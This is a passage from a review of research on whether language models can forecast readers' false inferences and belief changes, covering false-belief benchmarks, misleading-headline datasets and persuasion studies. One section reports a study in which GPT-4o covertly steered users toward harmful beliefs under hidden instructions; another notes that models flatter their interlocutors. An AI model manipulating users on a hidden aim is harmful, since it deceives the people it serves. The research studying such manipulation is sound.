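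When the last sentence used "thinks", both models and people also leaned more towards the first hiding place, whatever the character had seen. Saying that David thinks the wine is in the garage can hint that it isn't there, so the word alone may suggest a false belief.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested saved copies of models from different stages of training. Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance on false-belief tasks whatever their size. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models improved, and only late in training. Simpler abilities, such as reporting where an object was at the end of the story, generally came first.

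After the main stage of training, these two models scored above chance on false-belief passages when the last sentence used "thinks" but below chance when it used "looks for". Late in that stage, the largest model suddenly got worse at true-belief passages with "thinks". It seems to have partly learned that "thinks" signals a mistake. Later training on instructions and human preferences improved its answers to false-belief passages with "looks for". But when Rivière and colleagues asked about the character who had moved the object, who therefore always knew where it was, the model's answers still changed depending on what the other character had seen.

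### Frontier models in late 2026

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four more recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It first showed that many questions about nested beliefs are easier than they look. One example asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four saw the cake's last move and know that the others saw it, the answer is the cake's actual location. Only 36.2% of the second-order questions in ToMi, an older benchmark, depended on a different event for each layer of belief. In ExploreToM, another benchmark, the figure was 6.6%.

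You and colleagues then wrote HOPTOM, a benchmark in which 1,000 questions do have a separate event for each layer.

| Model | First-order, direct answer | First-order, step by step | Second-order, direct answer | Second-order, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92% | 94% | 62% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 93% | 33% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 98% | 35% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60% | 76% | 49% | 68% |

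The direct answers cover both prose and dialogue stories, but the step-by-step answers cover only prose stories, so small differences between the columns mean little. With step-by-step reasoning, three of the four models got at least 93% of the first-order questions right. They were much less reliable about what one character thinks another believes. On fourth-order questions, direct answers were right 20% of the time on average, and extended reasoning raised this to 60.5%.

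People also found the questions hard. In a small trial with three stories, they answered 33.3% of the questions correctly overall, although they could not reread the stories while answering.

CogToM covers a wider range of tasks, with 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. Tong and colleagues tested 22 models released between 2023 and late 2025. The Llama 2 models scored 45–55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored over 80%. The results were uneven in ways that would be odd for a person. GPT-5.1 got 96% on questions about hidden emotions but only 62% on a task that children usually master earlier, about how characters' perceptions affect what they know and do.

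### Beliefs that a user states

In some tasks, the person states their false belief, so the model does not have to work it out. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. For example, if a user says that she believes the Sun goes round the Earth and then asks whether she believes it, the right answer is yes.

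The version published in 2025, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% when the user's stated belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models often corrected the user's belief instead of acknowledging that she held it.

Nature Asia's press release on the paper (2025) compares models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) with GPT-4o and later models. When users stated a belief in the first person, older models were on average 38.6% less likely to acknowledge it if it was false than if it was true, and newer models were 34.3% less likely. When the belief belonged to a third person, as in "Mary believes that…", the reduction was 15.5% for older models and 1.6% for newer ones. The gap between true and false beliefs was therefore about nine-tenths smaller in newer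 models for third persons, but only slightly smaller for users.

The newer models could handle Mary's false belief, so their trouble with the user's probably does not come from an inability to represent false beliefs. They may have learned in training to correct users' mistakes. Omar is a third person, so the smaller gap is more relevant to forecasts about him. But a chatbot's reader is usually its user, and a model that corrects users too readily might also predict that they will believe the truth. KaBLE does not test this, because it tells the model what the person believes instead of asking it to predict the belief.

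### From passing the tasks to predicting wrong inferences

To treat a high score on false-belief tasks as evidence that a model can predict wrong inferences, one has to accept something like the following argument:

1. The model correctly says what characters in new stories falsely believe.
2. It does so by keeping track of what each character has seen and heard, and not by a shortcut that works only in familiar stories.
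3. Keeping track of what people have seen and heard is enough to work out what a reader will conclude from a true sentence.
4. This also works when readers differ in background.

The HOPTOM scores support the first premise for most of the frontier models tested, as long as the question is about only one character's belief.

Critics of the second premise say that models exploit word statistics. A model trained on many stories about moved objects can learn that the answer is usually the first hiding place, particularly after the word "thinks". Ullman's transparent bag and the results of Rivière and colleagues both fit this explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar fragility in later models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to slightly above chance on stories from ExploreToM, and fine-tuning on such stories improved accuracy by about 27 points. The improvement could come from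 better reasoning about beliefs or from familiarity with the format.

One reply is that the same statistics partly predict people's answers. In the study of 41 models, the best model's log odds explained 26% of the variation in people's answers between passages. The word "thinks" also affected people about as much as it affected the models on average. So sensitivity to wording alone does not show that a model cannot track beliefs, unless it also shows that people cannot.

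The reply holds only in part, because what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any of the models. What the character had seen also still predicted people's answers after Trott and colleagues controlled for each model's log odds. Word statistics, as far as these models capture them, can explain the effect of "thinks" on people but only part of people's sensitivity to what the character knows.

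You et al. found more direct evidence that models use the relevant event by hiding single paragraphs of a story from two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the event that settled the question made its answer at least 160,000 times less probable. Hiding the paragraphs that settled only the outer layers of the belief had much less effect. When the models got a fourth-order question wrong, they had often answered a simpler question that left out one or more of the people. They seem to have tried to follow the story but stopped too early, rather than ignoring it and relying on familiar words.

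Another objection, which *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) attributes to Bortoletto and colleagues, is that tests designed for people rely on a consistency that models lack. A child who passes with a marble will probably pass with a toy car, but GPT-3.5 could pass with an opaque bag and fail with a transparent one. Some researchers have responded to such criticisms by building interactive tasks, such as those in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), in which a model has to cause a belief. The dispute matters in practice because some people propose using theory-of-mind tests in safety testing.

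A model may also identify a belief correctly and then fail to use it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested only three models, all fairly small. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time, with two options to choose from. This is like saying that Sally doesn't know about the box and then predicting that she will look there. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from not applying what it had already worked out.

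### Interpreting a true sentence

The third premise is much weaker than the second. Answering a question about Sally only requires finding the last event she witnessed and reporting where the marble was then. You et al. wrote a short program that does this for nested beliefs. When they gave it accurate records of who had seen and heard what, it answered all 90 test questions correctly.

Such a search would not find Omar's belief, because nobody told him that the trial had 200 people. His belief is also a matter of degree, unlike Sally's. You et al. say their method leaves out uncertainty and beliefs that people infer from indirect cues.

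White lies are a little closer to the seller's case, because the false belief comes from someone's words. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on 100 conversations containing white lies, and all nine did substantially worse than people. But the statement in a white lie is false, so if the listener trusts the speaker, one can predict her false belief by repeating the lie.

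A few CogToM tasks come closer still to testing whether a model can predict a wrong inference. In one, David wipes spilt whiskey off his forehead on a plane, and a flight attendant who didn't see the spill wrongly infers that he is hot and asks whether he wants the air conditioning on. Two annotators independently chose the same answer to 73% of the questions in this task, compared with 96% for ordinary stories about moved objects. The disagreement predates the final revision of the questions, but it suggests that stories leave more room for doubt about what a character will wrongly infer than about what a character failed to see.

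In another task, a true statement misleads the listeners. A prisoner truthfully tells the enemy Blue Army that his side's tanks are by the sea, but the Blue Army assumes he is lying and searches the mountains. The Blue Army forms a false belief because it distrusts the prisoner, whereas Omar forms his because he trusts the seller. The model is also told where the Blue Army went and only has to give the reasons, so it can answer the questions without predicting anything.

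### Readers with different backgrounds

In the classic task, the answer would be the same if Omar or Ruth took Sally's place and saw the same events, because her background doesn't matter. The task therefore doesn't support the fourth premise, but two of CogToM's tasks do involve differences in what people know.

In the first task, the model chooses how to mention snow in letters to two pen pals. Susan lives at a high latitude and knows snow well, while Juanita lives on the equator and needs an explanation. The 22 models averaged over 70% on this task. Tong and colleagues caution that models may have picked up the right style from explanatory texts without tracking what a reader knows. The task also tests whether a model can write for a reader, not whether it can predict what she will believe afterwards, and leaving out the explanation would confuse Juanita more than mislead her.

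The second is closest to the case of Ruth and Omar. A box holds 24 sweets, and a salesperson has told Liu Qian that almost a third of them have a gummy filling. Chen Hao, who hasn't heard this, looks at 12 of the sweets and tells Liu Qian that two of them are filled. According to the answer key, Liu Qian will estimate that the box contains seven filled sweets and Chen Hao will estimate four. The same true information leads them to different estimates because only Liu Qian had heard the salesperson's claim.

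The researchers chose these answers by reasoning about the story, without asking anyone in Liu Qian's position for an estimate. Someone who trusted the sample more than the salesperson might well say five. The story also never gives the actual number of filled sweets, so we can't tell whose estimate is further off. Tong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft more stories of this kind, but the numbers it proposed were unsatisfactory, so a person had to revise them.

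### The five requirements

| Requirement | Sally and Anne, with true-belief control | Prisoner and tanks | Filled sweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | No, nobody tells Sally anything | Yes | Yes |
| The inferred claim is false | Yes, though Sally does not infer it from a statement | Yes | Unknown |
| The tester measures the reader's belief | No | No | No |
| Readers differ, and their descriptions give a clue | Only in what they saw | No | Yes |
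| The tester compares the score with simple baselines | Yes | Only guessing (25%) | Only guessing (25%) |

The main strength of the classic false-belief task is that the scores of simple baseline strategies are known in advance. With equal numbers of true-belief and false-belief stories, a model that always names the first hiding place scores exactly 50%, and so does one that always names the object's real location.

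None of the three tasks measures what a reader came to believe. Sally is fictional, so she has no actual beliefs to measure. The 613 people in Trott and colleagues' study reported what they thought a character believed, so they were making the same kind of prediction as the model, and their own beliefs weren't what it had to predict. The task about filled sweets would be easier to turn into a direct test. A tester could fix the real number of filled sweets at ten, tell some participants what the salesperson said, show everyone the same true report about 12 of the sweets, and ask each participant for an estimate.

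## Predicting the conclusion a misleading text invites

In a false-belief task, the story determines what the character believes. In other tests, a model reads a real headline or social media post and predicts what readers will conclude from it. This is closer to predicting what Omar will infer from the seller's sentence, but the text doesn't determine the right answer. Researchers have mostly chosen it without asking readers.

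### Reactions to headlines

*Misinfo Reaction Frames* (Gabriel, Hallinan and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. It uses 25,164 headlines and claims about Covid-19, climate change and cancer, some reliable and some not. For each one, paid online workers described what its writer was implying, how readers would feel and what readers would do, and marked whether it looked like real news or misinformation.

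Gabriel and colleagues trained T5 and GPT-2, which are tiny by today's standards, on workers' answers about what headlines imply. One worker wrote that a headline about Thai police arresting a cat for breaking a curfew implied "governments are ludicrous and obtuse". T5 generated the implication that Thailand enforces lockdowns, and GPT-2 generated the implication that animals can be dangerous.

One baseline in the study copied the workers' answer for the most similar headline in the training data. The largest T5 model scored 87.9 for implied messages on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and this baseline scored 86.4. The model's lead was larger on a measure of shared wording (50.9 versus 34.5).

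Gabriel and colleagues asked workers to consider the reaction a story "might invoke from someone reading" it, so most labels describe an imagined reader. When a worker left a reaction blank, the researchers filled it in with a randomly chosen stock phrase, such as "feel suspicious". Only the judgement of whether a headline looked real was clearly the worker's own belief. The workers were also unusually hard to fool, because the researchers had removed anyone less than 70% accurate at telling real news from misinformation.

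### The likely and the warranted interpretation

Yi built on this work with the RCMN dataset of 2,216 fact-checked messages. For each message, the dataset records the interpretation a reader is likely to reach and the one the evidence warrants. Yi calls the difference between them misleadingness. Three more labels cover the misleading mechanism, the emotional intensity and the apparent purpose.

Readers of the post about US poverty under two presidents would likely conclude that Donald Trump's policies reduced poverty and Joe Biden's increased it. The evidence doesn't warrant that conclusion, partly because the choice of poverty measure affects the comparison. Yi labels the mechanism as omission or selective presentation, the emotional intensity as moderate and the purpose as persuasive.

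Many of the other messages are less subtle. About 16% of those with a labelled mechanism involve fabricated or altered content. When a claim is simply false, the likely reader interpretation is often the claim itself, which is easy to predict.

Yi gave five models each message with its speaker, date and context, but without the fact-check. The models had to state how a reader would likely interpret the message and choose one of six mechanisms or "not misleading".

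| Model | Interpretations with the same meaning as the label | Macro-F1 for the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97% | 0.520 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 0.333 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 0.383 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 91% | 0.206 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84% | 0.170 |

For each mechanism, F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's uses of that label that were right and R is the share of the true cases it found. Macro-F1 is the average of these F1 scores over all seven options. The low scores make sense, because it is hard to tell that a post omits something without knowing the missing fact.

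The high scores for reader interpretations are less impressive than they look because the context sometimes reveals the answer. In one example, West Virginia governor Jim Justice posts that US credit card debt has passed $1 trillion for the first time. The context adds that he was criticising President Biden's economic policies and linked the debt to "Bidenomics". A model could do well by repeating this, and Yi did not compare the models with a baseline that simply repeats the context.

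Yi did not collect readers' own reports of what they had concluded from a message. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the evidence from the fact-checkers' articles, a model, apparently the same one, proposed the labels, and people checked the labels against the evidence and corrected them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the five models tested, and its interpretations shared more wording with the labels than any other model's did, as one would expect if it had drafted them.

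Yi reports that the likely and warranted interpretations matched for all but one of the messages labelled not misleading. This only weakly supports the definition, because the same process produced the label and both interpretations.

### Headlines without the article

*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares what people would understand from a news preview (a headline and picture) with what they would understand from the full article. One preview shows soldiers with the headline "Members of the Turkish military stand guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square", which suggests that the army is keeping order. But according to the article, part of the army had just attempted a coup, which failed and left more than 265 people dead.

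The researchers used GPT-4.1 to label the previews:

1. The model saw only the preview and wrote what a reader would understand from it.
2. It read the article and wrote what an informed reader would understand.
3. It labelled the preview as misleading if the second account overturned the first on a central point, such as what happened or who was responsible.

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the same previews independently, and Li and colleagues discarded those on which the two models disagreed (just under 16%). The final set has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading. Missing background was the main cause in about two-thirds of the misleading ones.

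The models saw both the preview and the article. The best model without special training, Qwen3-VL-235B, labelled 86% of previews correctly but identified 76% of the misleading ones. A much smaller version, Qwen3-VL-8B, labelled 68% correctly and identified 42% of the misleading ones. Training the smaller model on examples that compared the understanding a reader gets from the preview with the one they get from the article raised these figures to 86% and 88%.

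Before this training, the small model's accuracy rose by 13 points when Li and colleagues replaced its accounts of what each of the two readers would understand with GPT-4.1's. If GPT-4.1's accounts were right, part of the small model's difficulty was in working out what each reader would understand.

Three people checked those accounts and agreed with 95% of the ones based on previews. However, they could see the model's account and the full article when they judged whether the account matched their own understanding. Someone who has just read about a coup may find it hard to say what the photograph alone would have suggested.

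The checkers disagreed about the Turkish preview. Some thought it showed routine guard duty and called it misleading. Others associated it with a major military action, so the article didn't contradict their impression. Reader-specific prediction is meant to capture such differences, but the dataset gives each preview only one label. Discarding the previews on which the two models gave different answers may have removed more such cases. Many people who saw this preview soon after the coup would already have known about the coup, unlike the reader GPT-4.1 simulated.

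### When the reader is another model

In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) measured how each receiver understood a message, but the receivers were language models. They were interested in systems where models pass tasks to one another and may misunderstand what to do.

The researchers sent 6,629 factual questions to five open-weight models. In separate calls, each model had to identify what the question was asking for from three options: the intended task, a similar but wrong task, and "none of these". For example, a model might misinterpret a question asking for a designer's name as asking what category of person the designer belongs to. The researchers repeated this six times for each question, varying the wording and the order of the options.

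Qwen3.6 misread 1.7% of the time and Nemotron-3 Nano 10.7%. Within each of the six question sets, the worst receiver misread 4 to 13 times as often as the best. Some of this gap came from the multiple-choice format, because Nemotron tended to avoid the last option and misread 24.5% of the time when the right answer was last. Excluding those cases for all receivers reduced the overall ratio from 6.2 to 3.8.

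Yang and colleagues then trained a small predictor to estimate, before a message was sent, how likely a given receiver was to misread it. Given one message that the receiver misread and one that it understood, the predictor gave the misread one the higher risk 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A language model that judged only how ambiguous each message was scored 55% on the same comparison.

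Telling the predictor which model would receive the message hardly improved this ranking. A version without that information also scored 73%. The information reduced the mean squared error by about 4%, from 0.0414 to 0.0398. It mainly helped the predictor learn how often each receiver misreads in general, rather than which messages will mislead that receiver.

In another experiment, the researchers used the predicted risks to guide rewriting, which cut misreadings from 4.16% to 2.31%. Most of the improvement came from adding a line specifying what kind of answer the sender wanted, which helped every receiver. Using the receiver's true identity made almost no difference (2.30%). Similarly, adding "in a trial of 20 people" to the seller's sentence would help Omar without harming Ruth. A writer may therefore be able to prevent a misunderstanding without knowing who is reading.

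The method, including the separate question about what the receiver understood, could be used with people. That question matters because 32% of the misreadings in this study still led to an answer that passed the automatic check.

These numbers probably don't carry over to Omar. The predictor learned from thousands of earlier responses by the same five receivers, and nobody will have that much data on him. Unlike Omar, a model can also answer six versions of a question without remembering the previous five. Most importantly, these receivers misunderstood what a question was asking, whereas Omar understands the seller's sentence but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

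### Being misled by a true hint

In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) tested whether true statements mislead the models themselves. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in Farsi and English, each with a true but misleading hint. One question is which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. The answer is Switzerland, but the hint is that he married a German student in 1931, and it leaves out that she was his second wife.

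The nine models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, averaged about 48% accuracy without a hint. With the hint, accuracy fell to 25% in Farsi and 23% in English, and the share of answers that matched the hint rose from about 22% to 66–67%. The prompt introduced each hint with "Here is a piece of information", so a cooperative reader would assume it was relevant. The models also had to reply with only an option number, so they couldn't explain any doubts.

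These results show that the models were easy to mislead, which is different from predicting that someone else will be misled. A model that wrongly answers "Germany" might correctly forecast that Omar will say the same by assuming he thinks as it does, without knowing that his belief is false. A model that knows the answer is Switzerland has a harder task, because it must set that knowledge aside. A tester could tell these cases apart by asking each model for its own answer as well as its forecast, and by including some readers who know about Jamalzadeh's first marriage.

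Making the dataset also required predicting which hints would mislead readers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 drafted the hints, and an annotator replaced those that seemed too vague or not misleading enough. The models' answers showed that the resulting hints usually did mislead, at least when the reader was a model.

### Labels made without readers

An annotator who writes down what "the reader" will conclude is also making a prediction. A model that agrees with the annotator has matched that prediction, and both may be wrong about what people who read the text actually conclude.

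Suppose an annotator and a model both predict that buyers who read the seller's sentence will have a credence of 0.95 in the 1% rate. The model matches the annotator exactly, but the real readers, Ruth and Omar, report 0.70 and 1.00. Its mean squared error on them is 0.0325, which is worse than the 0.0225 of a baseline that predicts their average.

More generally, let a be the correlation between the model's forecasts and the annotators' labels, and b the correlation between the labels and what readers report. The correlation between the model's forecasts and the readers' reports must then lie in the range

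ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a (the model's correlation with the labels) and b (the labels' correlation with readers) are both 0.9, the model's correlation with readers is at least 0.62. If b is only 0.5, it could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. Nobody has measured b for the interpretations in RCMN and the news previews, so we can learn very little about readers from even near-perfect agreement with the labels.

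The table applies the five requirements to each study.

| Requirement | Headline reactions | RCMN | News previews | Messages between models | True hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | No, the messages are questions | Yes |
| The inferred claim is false | Sometimes | Usually | In about half | The receiver mistakes the task | Yes |
| The tester measures the reader's belief | Only whether a headline looked real | No | No | Yes, but the readers are models | Yes, but the readers are models |
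| Readers differ, and their descriptions give a clue | No | No | No | Yes, from the receiver's identity or past answers | No |
| The tester compares forecasts with simple baselines | Yes | No | Only guessing (50%) | Yes | Nobody makes a forecast |

The best defence of these labels is that annotators speak the same language as the audience and share many of its assumptions, so their guesses should be much better than chance. This is especially plausible for posts like the one about poverty, where the intended conclusion is obvious and fact-checkers intervened because the claim was already circulating. If so, b may be high for the average reader of such posts, and a model that matches the labels has probably learned something about what people conclude.

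That defence is reasonable for a typical reader of an obvious message, but it doesn't cover readers who differ from the annotators. It is also weaker when the annotators already know the truth. The annotators who checked Yi's labels had the fact-checkers' evidence, and the ones who checked the news previews had the article. They may overestimate how many people will notice a problem, or assume that a trick that fools some readers fools everyone.

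Researchers could settle much of this by estimating b on a sample. For the Turkish preview, they could recruit people with different knowledge of the coup, show them only the headline and picture, and ask what the soldiers were doing. Comparing a few hundred answers with the existing labels would show how well the labels match what readers infer, and for which readers they are wrong.

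## Predicting how far a person's belief will move

Some researchers ask readers what they believe before and after a message or a conversation with a chatbot, then check a model's forecast against each person's answer. These studies come closer to reader-specific prediction than those using labelled headlines, but most of the claims they test are matters of opinion.

### Advice from a chatbot with a hidden aim

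Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK for the PUPPET dataset in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. Each person chose an everyday question to ask a chatbot, such as "Should I start investing?" They answered a questionnaire about themselves and rated a related statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. Participants then exchanged 5 to 10 rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

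GPT-4o had secret instructions to steer some participants towards a harmful aim, such as a company's profit, and others towards a beneficial one. It gave the rest neutral advice. The hidden harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief. Ratings moved an average of 15.7 points up or down, but the median shift was close to zero, so many people hardly moved and some moved a lot.

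Four models then predicted each person's second rating from the statement, the first rating and the conversation, once without the person's profile and once with it. The typical error here is the root mean squared error, in points.

| Model | Correlation with actual shift, no profile | With profile | Typical error, no profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
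| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.43 | 21.9 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 | 21.3 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 21.3 | 20.8 |

Shen and colleagues did not compare these errors with a simple baseline, but their figures allow a rough comparison. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 22.4 points, which is the typical error of a baseline that predicts the average shift for everyone. Without profiles, GPT-4o's mean squared error was about 20% lower than this baseline's, and Llama's was about 4% lower. By Cronbach's rule, the largest possible reduction is the square of the correlation between forecast and actual shifts, which is 21% for GPT-4o and 19% for Llama. GPT-4o did about as well as its correlation allowed, while Llama's forecasts probably varied too much.

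The models look worse on average absolute error. Always predicting no change would give an error of 15.7 points. Without profiles, GPT-4o's error was 14.3, DeepSeek's 15.6, Gemini's 15.9 and Llama's 16.6. Predicting no change does well on this measure because the median shift was near zero.

Even the correlations may overstate how well the models predict belief change, for two reasons. First, someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but fall by 95, so a forecaster could get a positive correlation just by predicting that extreme ratings will move towards the middle. Second, the conversation includes the participant's own messages. If Omar writes "that's reassuring", the model can read his reaction instead of predicting it, but a writer checking in advance whether a sentence will mislead Omar has no reaction to read.

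All four models' forecasts correlated least with the actual shifts when GPT-4o had used the profile to pursue a beneficial aim (0.18 to 0.34). GPT-4o's forecasts correlated best, at 0.54, when it had used the profile to pursue a harmful aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt manipulation has more predictable effects. But three of the four models made errors of about the same size in every condition, so the higher correlation may only mean that people's shifts varied more when the aim was harmful.

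### Detectors of manipulative language

Shen and colleagues also tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulation could identify the conversations that moved people most. GPT-4o applied the methods' instructions to all 1,035 conversations and produced nine scores, for qualities such as truthfulness or the presence of a manipulative tactic. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the shift. The ninth, PersuSafety's rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14.

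The comparison with the forecasting models is not quite fair, because they also knew the first rating and had to predict the direction of the shift. It still supports the requirement that a tester measure belief rather than infer it from the text. A conversation can be full of pressure and flattery without changing the participant's belief, and a detector that flags it has still worked as intended.

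### Why profiles add so little

The detailed profiles in PUPPET covered age, education, income, work, hobbies, personality, moral values and attitudes to AI. Yet adding them raised the correlation noticeably only for DeepSeek, and no model's typical error fell by much more than half a point. Either the models can't use such information, or it is of little use for predicting how far a person's belief will move.

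Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, found evidence that even a perfect forecaster would gain little from knowing people's demographic and personality traits. Their 391 UK participants gave their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. They rated each view on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and rated it again. A regression showed that the starting view, the topic and familiarity with it predicted the shift. Part-time employment was the only demographic or personality trait that did.

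Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also simulated each participant. When Pohl and colleagues removed the demographic and personality details for three of the models, the simulations got neither consistently better nor consistently worse. GPT-5.2's simulated belief shifts did vary with ethnicity and qualifications, and Claude Opus 4.6's with agreeableness, but none of these traits predicted the participants' real shifts.

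An older study, *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), suggests that models also overlook useful information. It used debates about abortion, gay marriage and the death penalty from a website where voters recorded their views. A small statistical model trained on voters' traits and declared positions predicted their views before the debate with 55% accuracy. GPT-4 reached at most 45% when given both kinds of information. But the declared positions covered those same three subjects, so they showed where voters already stood rather than how they would respond to an argument. The statistical model had also learned from other voters on the site, while GPT-4 had not.

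Profiles seem to help models predict what a person believes more than how far that belief will move. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine small open-weight models predicted whether people agreed with a statement. Their average macro-F1 was 50.5% with no information about the person, 56.0% with demographics, 56.5% with the person's earlier opinions and 57.8% with both. In PUPPET, the forecasters already had the person's first rating, so a profile could add less.

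The starting view mattered a great deal in Pohl and colleagues' simulations. When the six models had to guess each person's starting view from the profile, all six produced final views that differed systematically from people's.

PUPPET's profiles contained nothing as specific as Omar's belief about the size of the trial, so the result doesn't show whether a model could use that kind of detail.

### Replies that changed a poster's mind

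On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta", which records the reader's own judgment. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The researchers had eight models play the poster and classify each reply separately by whether it had changed the poster's view.

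Chen and colleagues measured agreement with the real posters by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Because half of the replies had succeeded, chance agreement was 50% however often a model predicted success. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so the models agreed with the posters on only 54% to 59% of replies. The models agreed with one another more than with the posters (kappa 0.19 to 0.55), so they seem to make some of the same mistakes about what persuades people.

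Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. Other features had different effects:

- Replies that used words not found in the original post had higher odds of persuading people (odds ratio 1.15) but lower odds of persuading the models (0.91).
- Confident wording helped slightly with people and made no reliable difference to the models.
- Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of the models on average. These were about 1% of all replies, so the figures are imprecise.
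- Replies that combined emotion with an appeal to experience or authority persuaded the models more often than people (49% against 43%).

In a second version, the models predicted, as outside observers, whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight were more likely to answer that it had not than when they played the poster. The change was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. As the poster, it wrongly accepted the reply in 37.6% of all cases and wrongly rejected it in 8.0%. As an observer, it wrongly predicted a change of view in 8.6% of cases and wrongly predicted no change in 38.2%. Its overall accuracy hardly changed (54% and 53%), so the new role mainly replaced one kind of error with the other.

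Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it. People tend to do the opposite and think others are easier to persuade than they are. A developer may therefore get very different answers by asking a model "would this convince you?" and "would this convince Omar?", and neither answer is reliable.

The test was hard in ways that have little to do with understanding readers. The models had no information about the posters beyond their posts and weren't told in the instructions that half of the replies had succeeded. A reply may also have persuaded a poster who didn't award it a delta.

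A forecast based only on how often persuasion succeeds on average can be more accurate than a language model that has read the discussion. In *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026), two Llama 3.1 models read part of a ChangeMyView discussion and estimated the probability that the poster would award a delta, which marks a changed view. The larger model's Brier score was 35% worse than that of a forecast based on the average success rate. After the researchers rescaled the model's estimates using a small amount of data, its score was still 3% worse.

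### An explicit model of linked beliefs

Researchers can represent the reader's beliefs explicitly and calculate how a message should change them, instead of asking a language model for a forecast. Moore and colleagues did this with Bayesian networks, which are sets of claims joined by conditional probabilities. For example, someone who believes that short videos reduce attention span is more likely to agree that social media are making people stupid. Moore's team built networks for 27 such propositions, with an average of about three and a half supporting beliefs each.

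After each message from the persuader, the simulation takes three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. It records which beliefs each argument bears on, in which direction, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. The program raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs. The size of the change depends on the argument's relevance and on the kind of appeal that the simulated person responds to.
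3. A language model writes the person's reply from the updated beliefs.

A small network for the seller's sentence shows the principle. Suppose a third buyer has read it and is unsure whether the trial had 20 people or 200. Her credence in the 1% rate would be 0.70 in the first case and about 1.00 in the second. If L is her probability that the trial was large, her overall credence is

L × 1.00 + (1 − L) × 0.70

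With L at 0.5, this is 0.85. If she then hears that the company usually runs large trials and L rises to 0.9, the result becomes 0.97. Unlike a forecast of 0.97 alone, the calculation shows which belief causes the error, so a writer could see that stating the trial size would correct it.

The evidence that these networks match people is thin. GPT-5.4 read transcripts and rated how human the belief changes looked, from 0 to 100. It gave the networks 81 and real participants 80. It gave ordinary prompted models about 64, even when their prompt described the network.

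A more direct test used 76 people who had rated both a proposition and its supporting beliefs, before and after a conversation. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both kinds of prompted model. The error was 0.151 when the forecast came from another participant with similar starting beliefs. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot result because the gaps are tiny and the test covered one proposition. The average of several similar participants would have been a harder baseline to beat, because a single person is a noisy predictor.

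Their participants fell into two groups of similar size. One group moved an average of about 0.04 towards the persuader's side, and the other about 0.44. Pohl and colleagues found a similar contrast between people and their simulations, with models changing their views more often but by smaller amounts.

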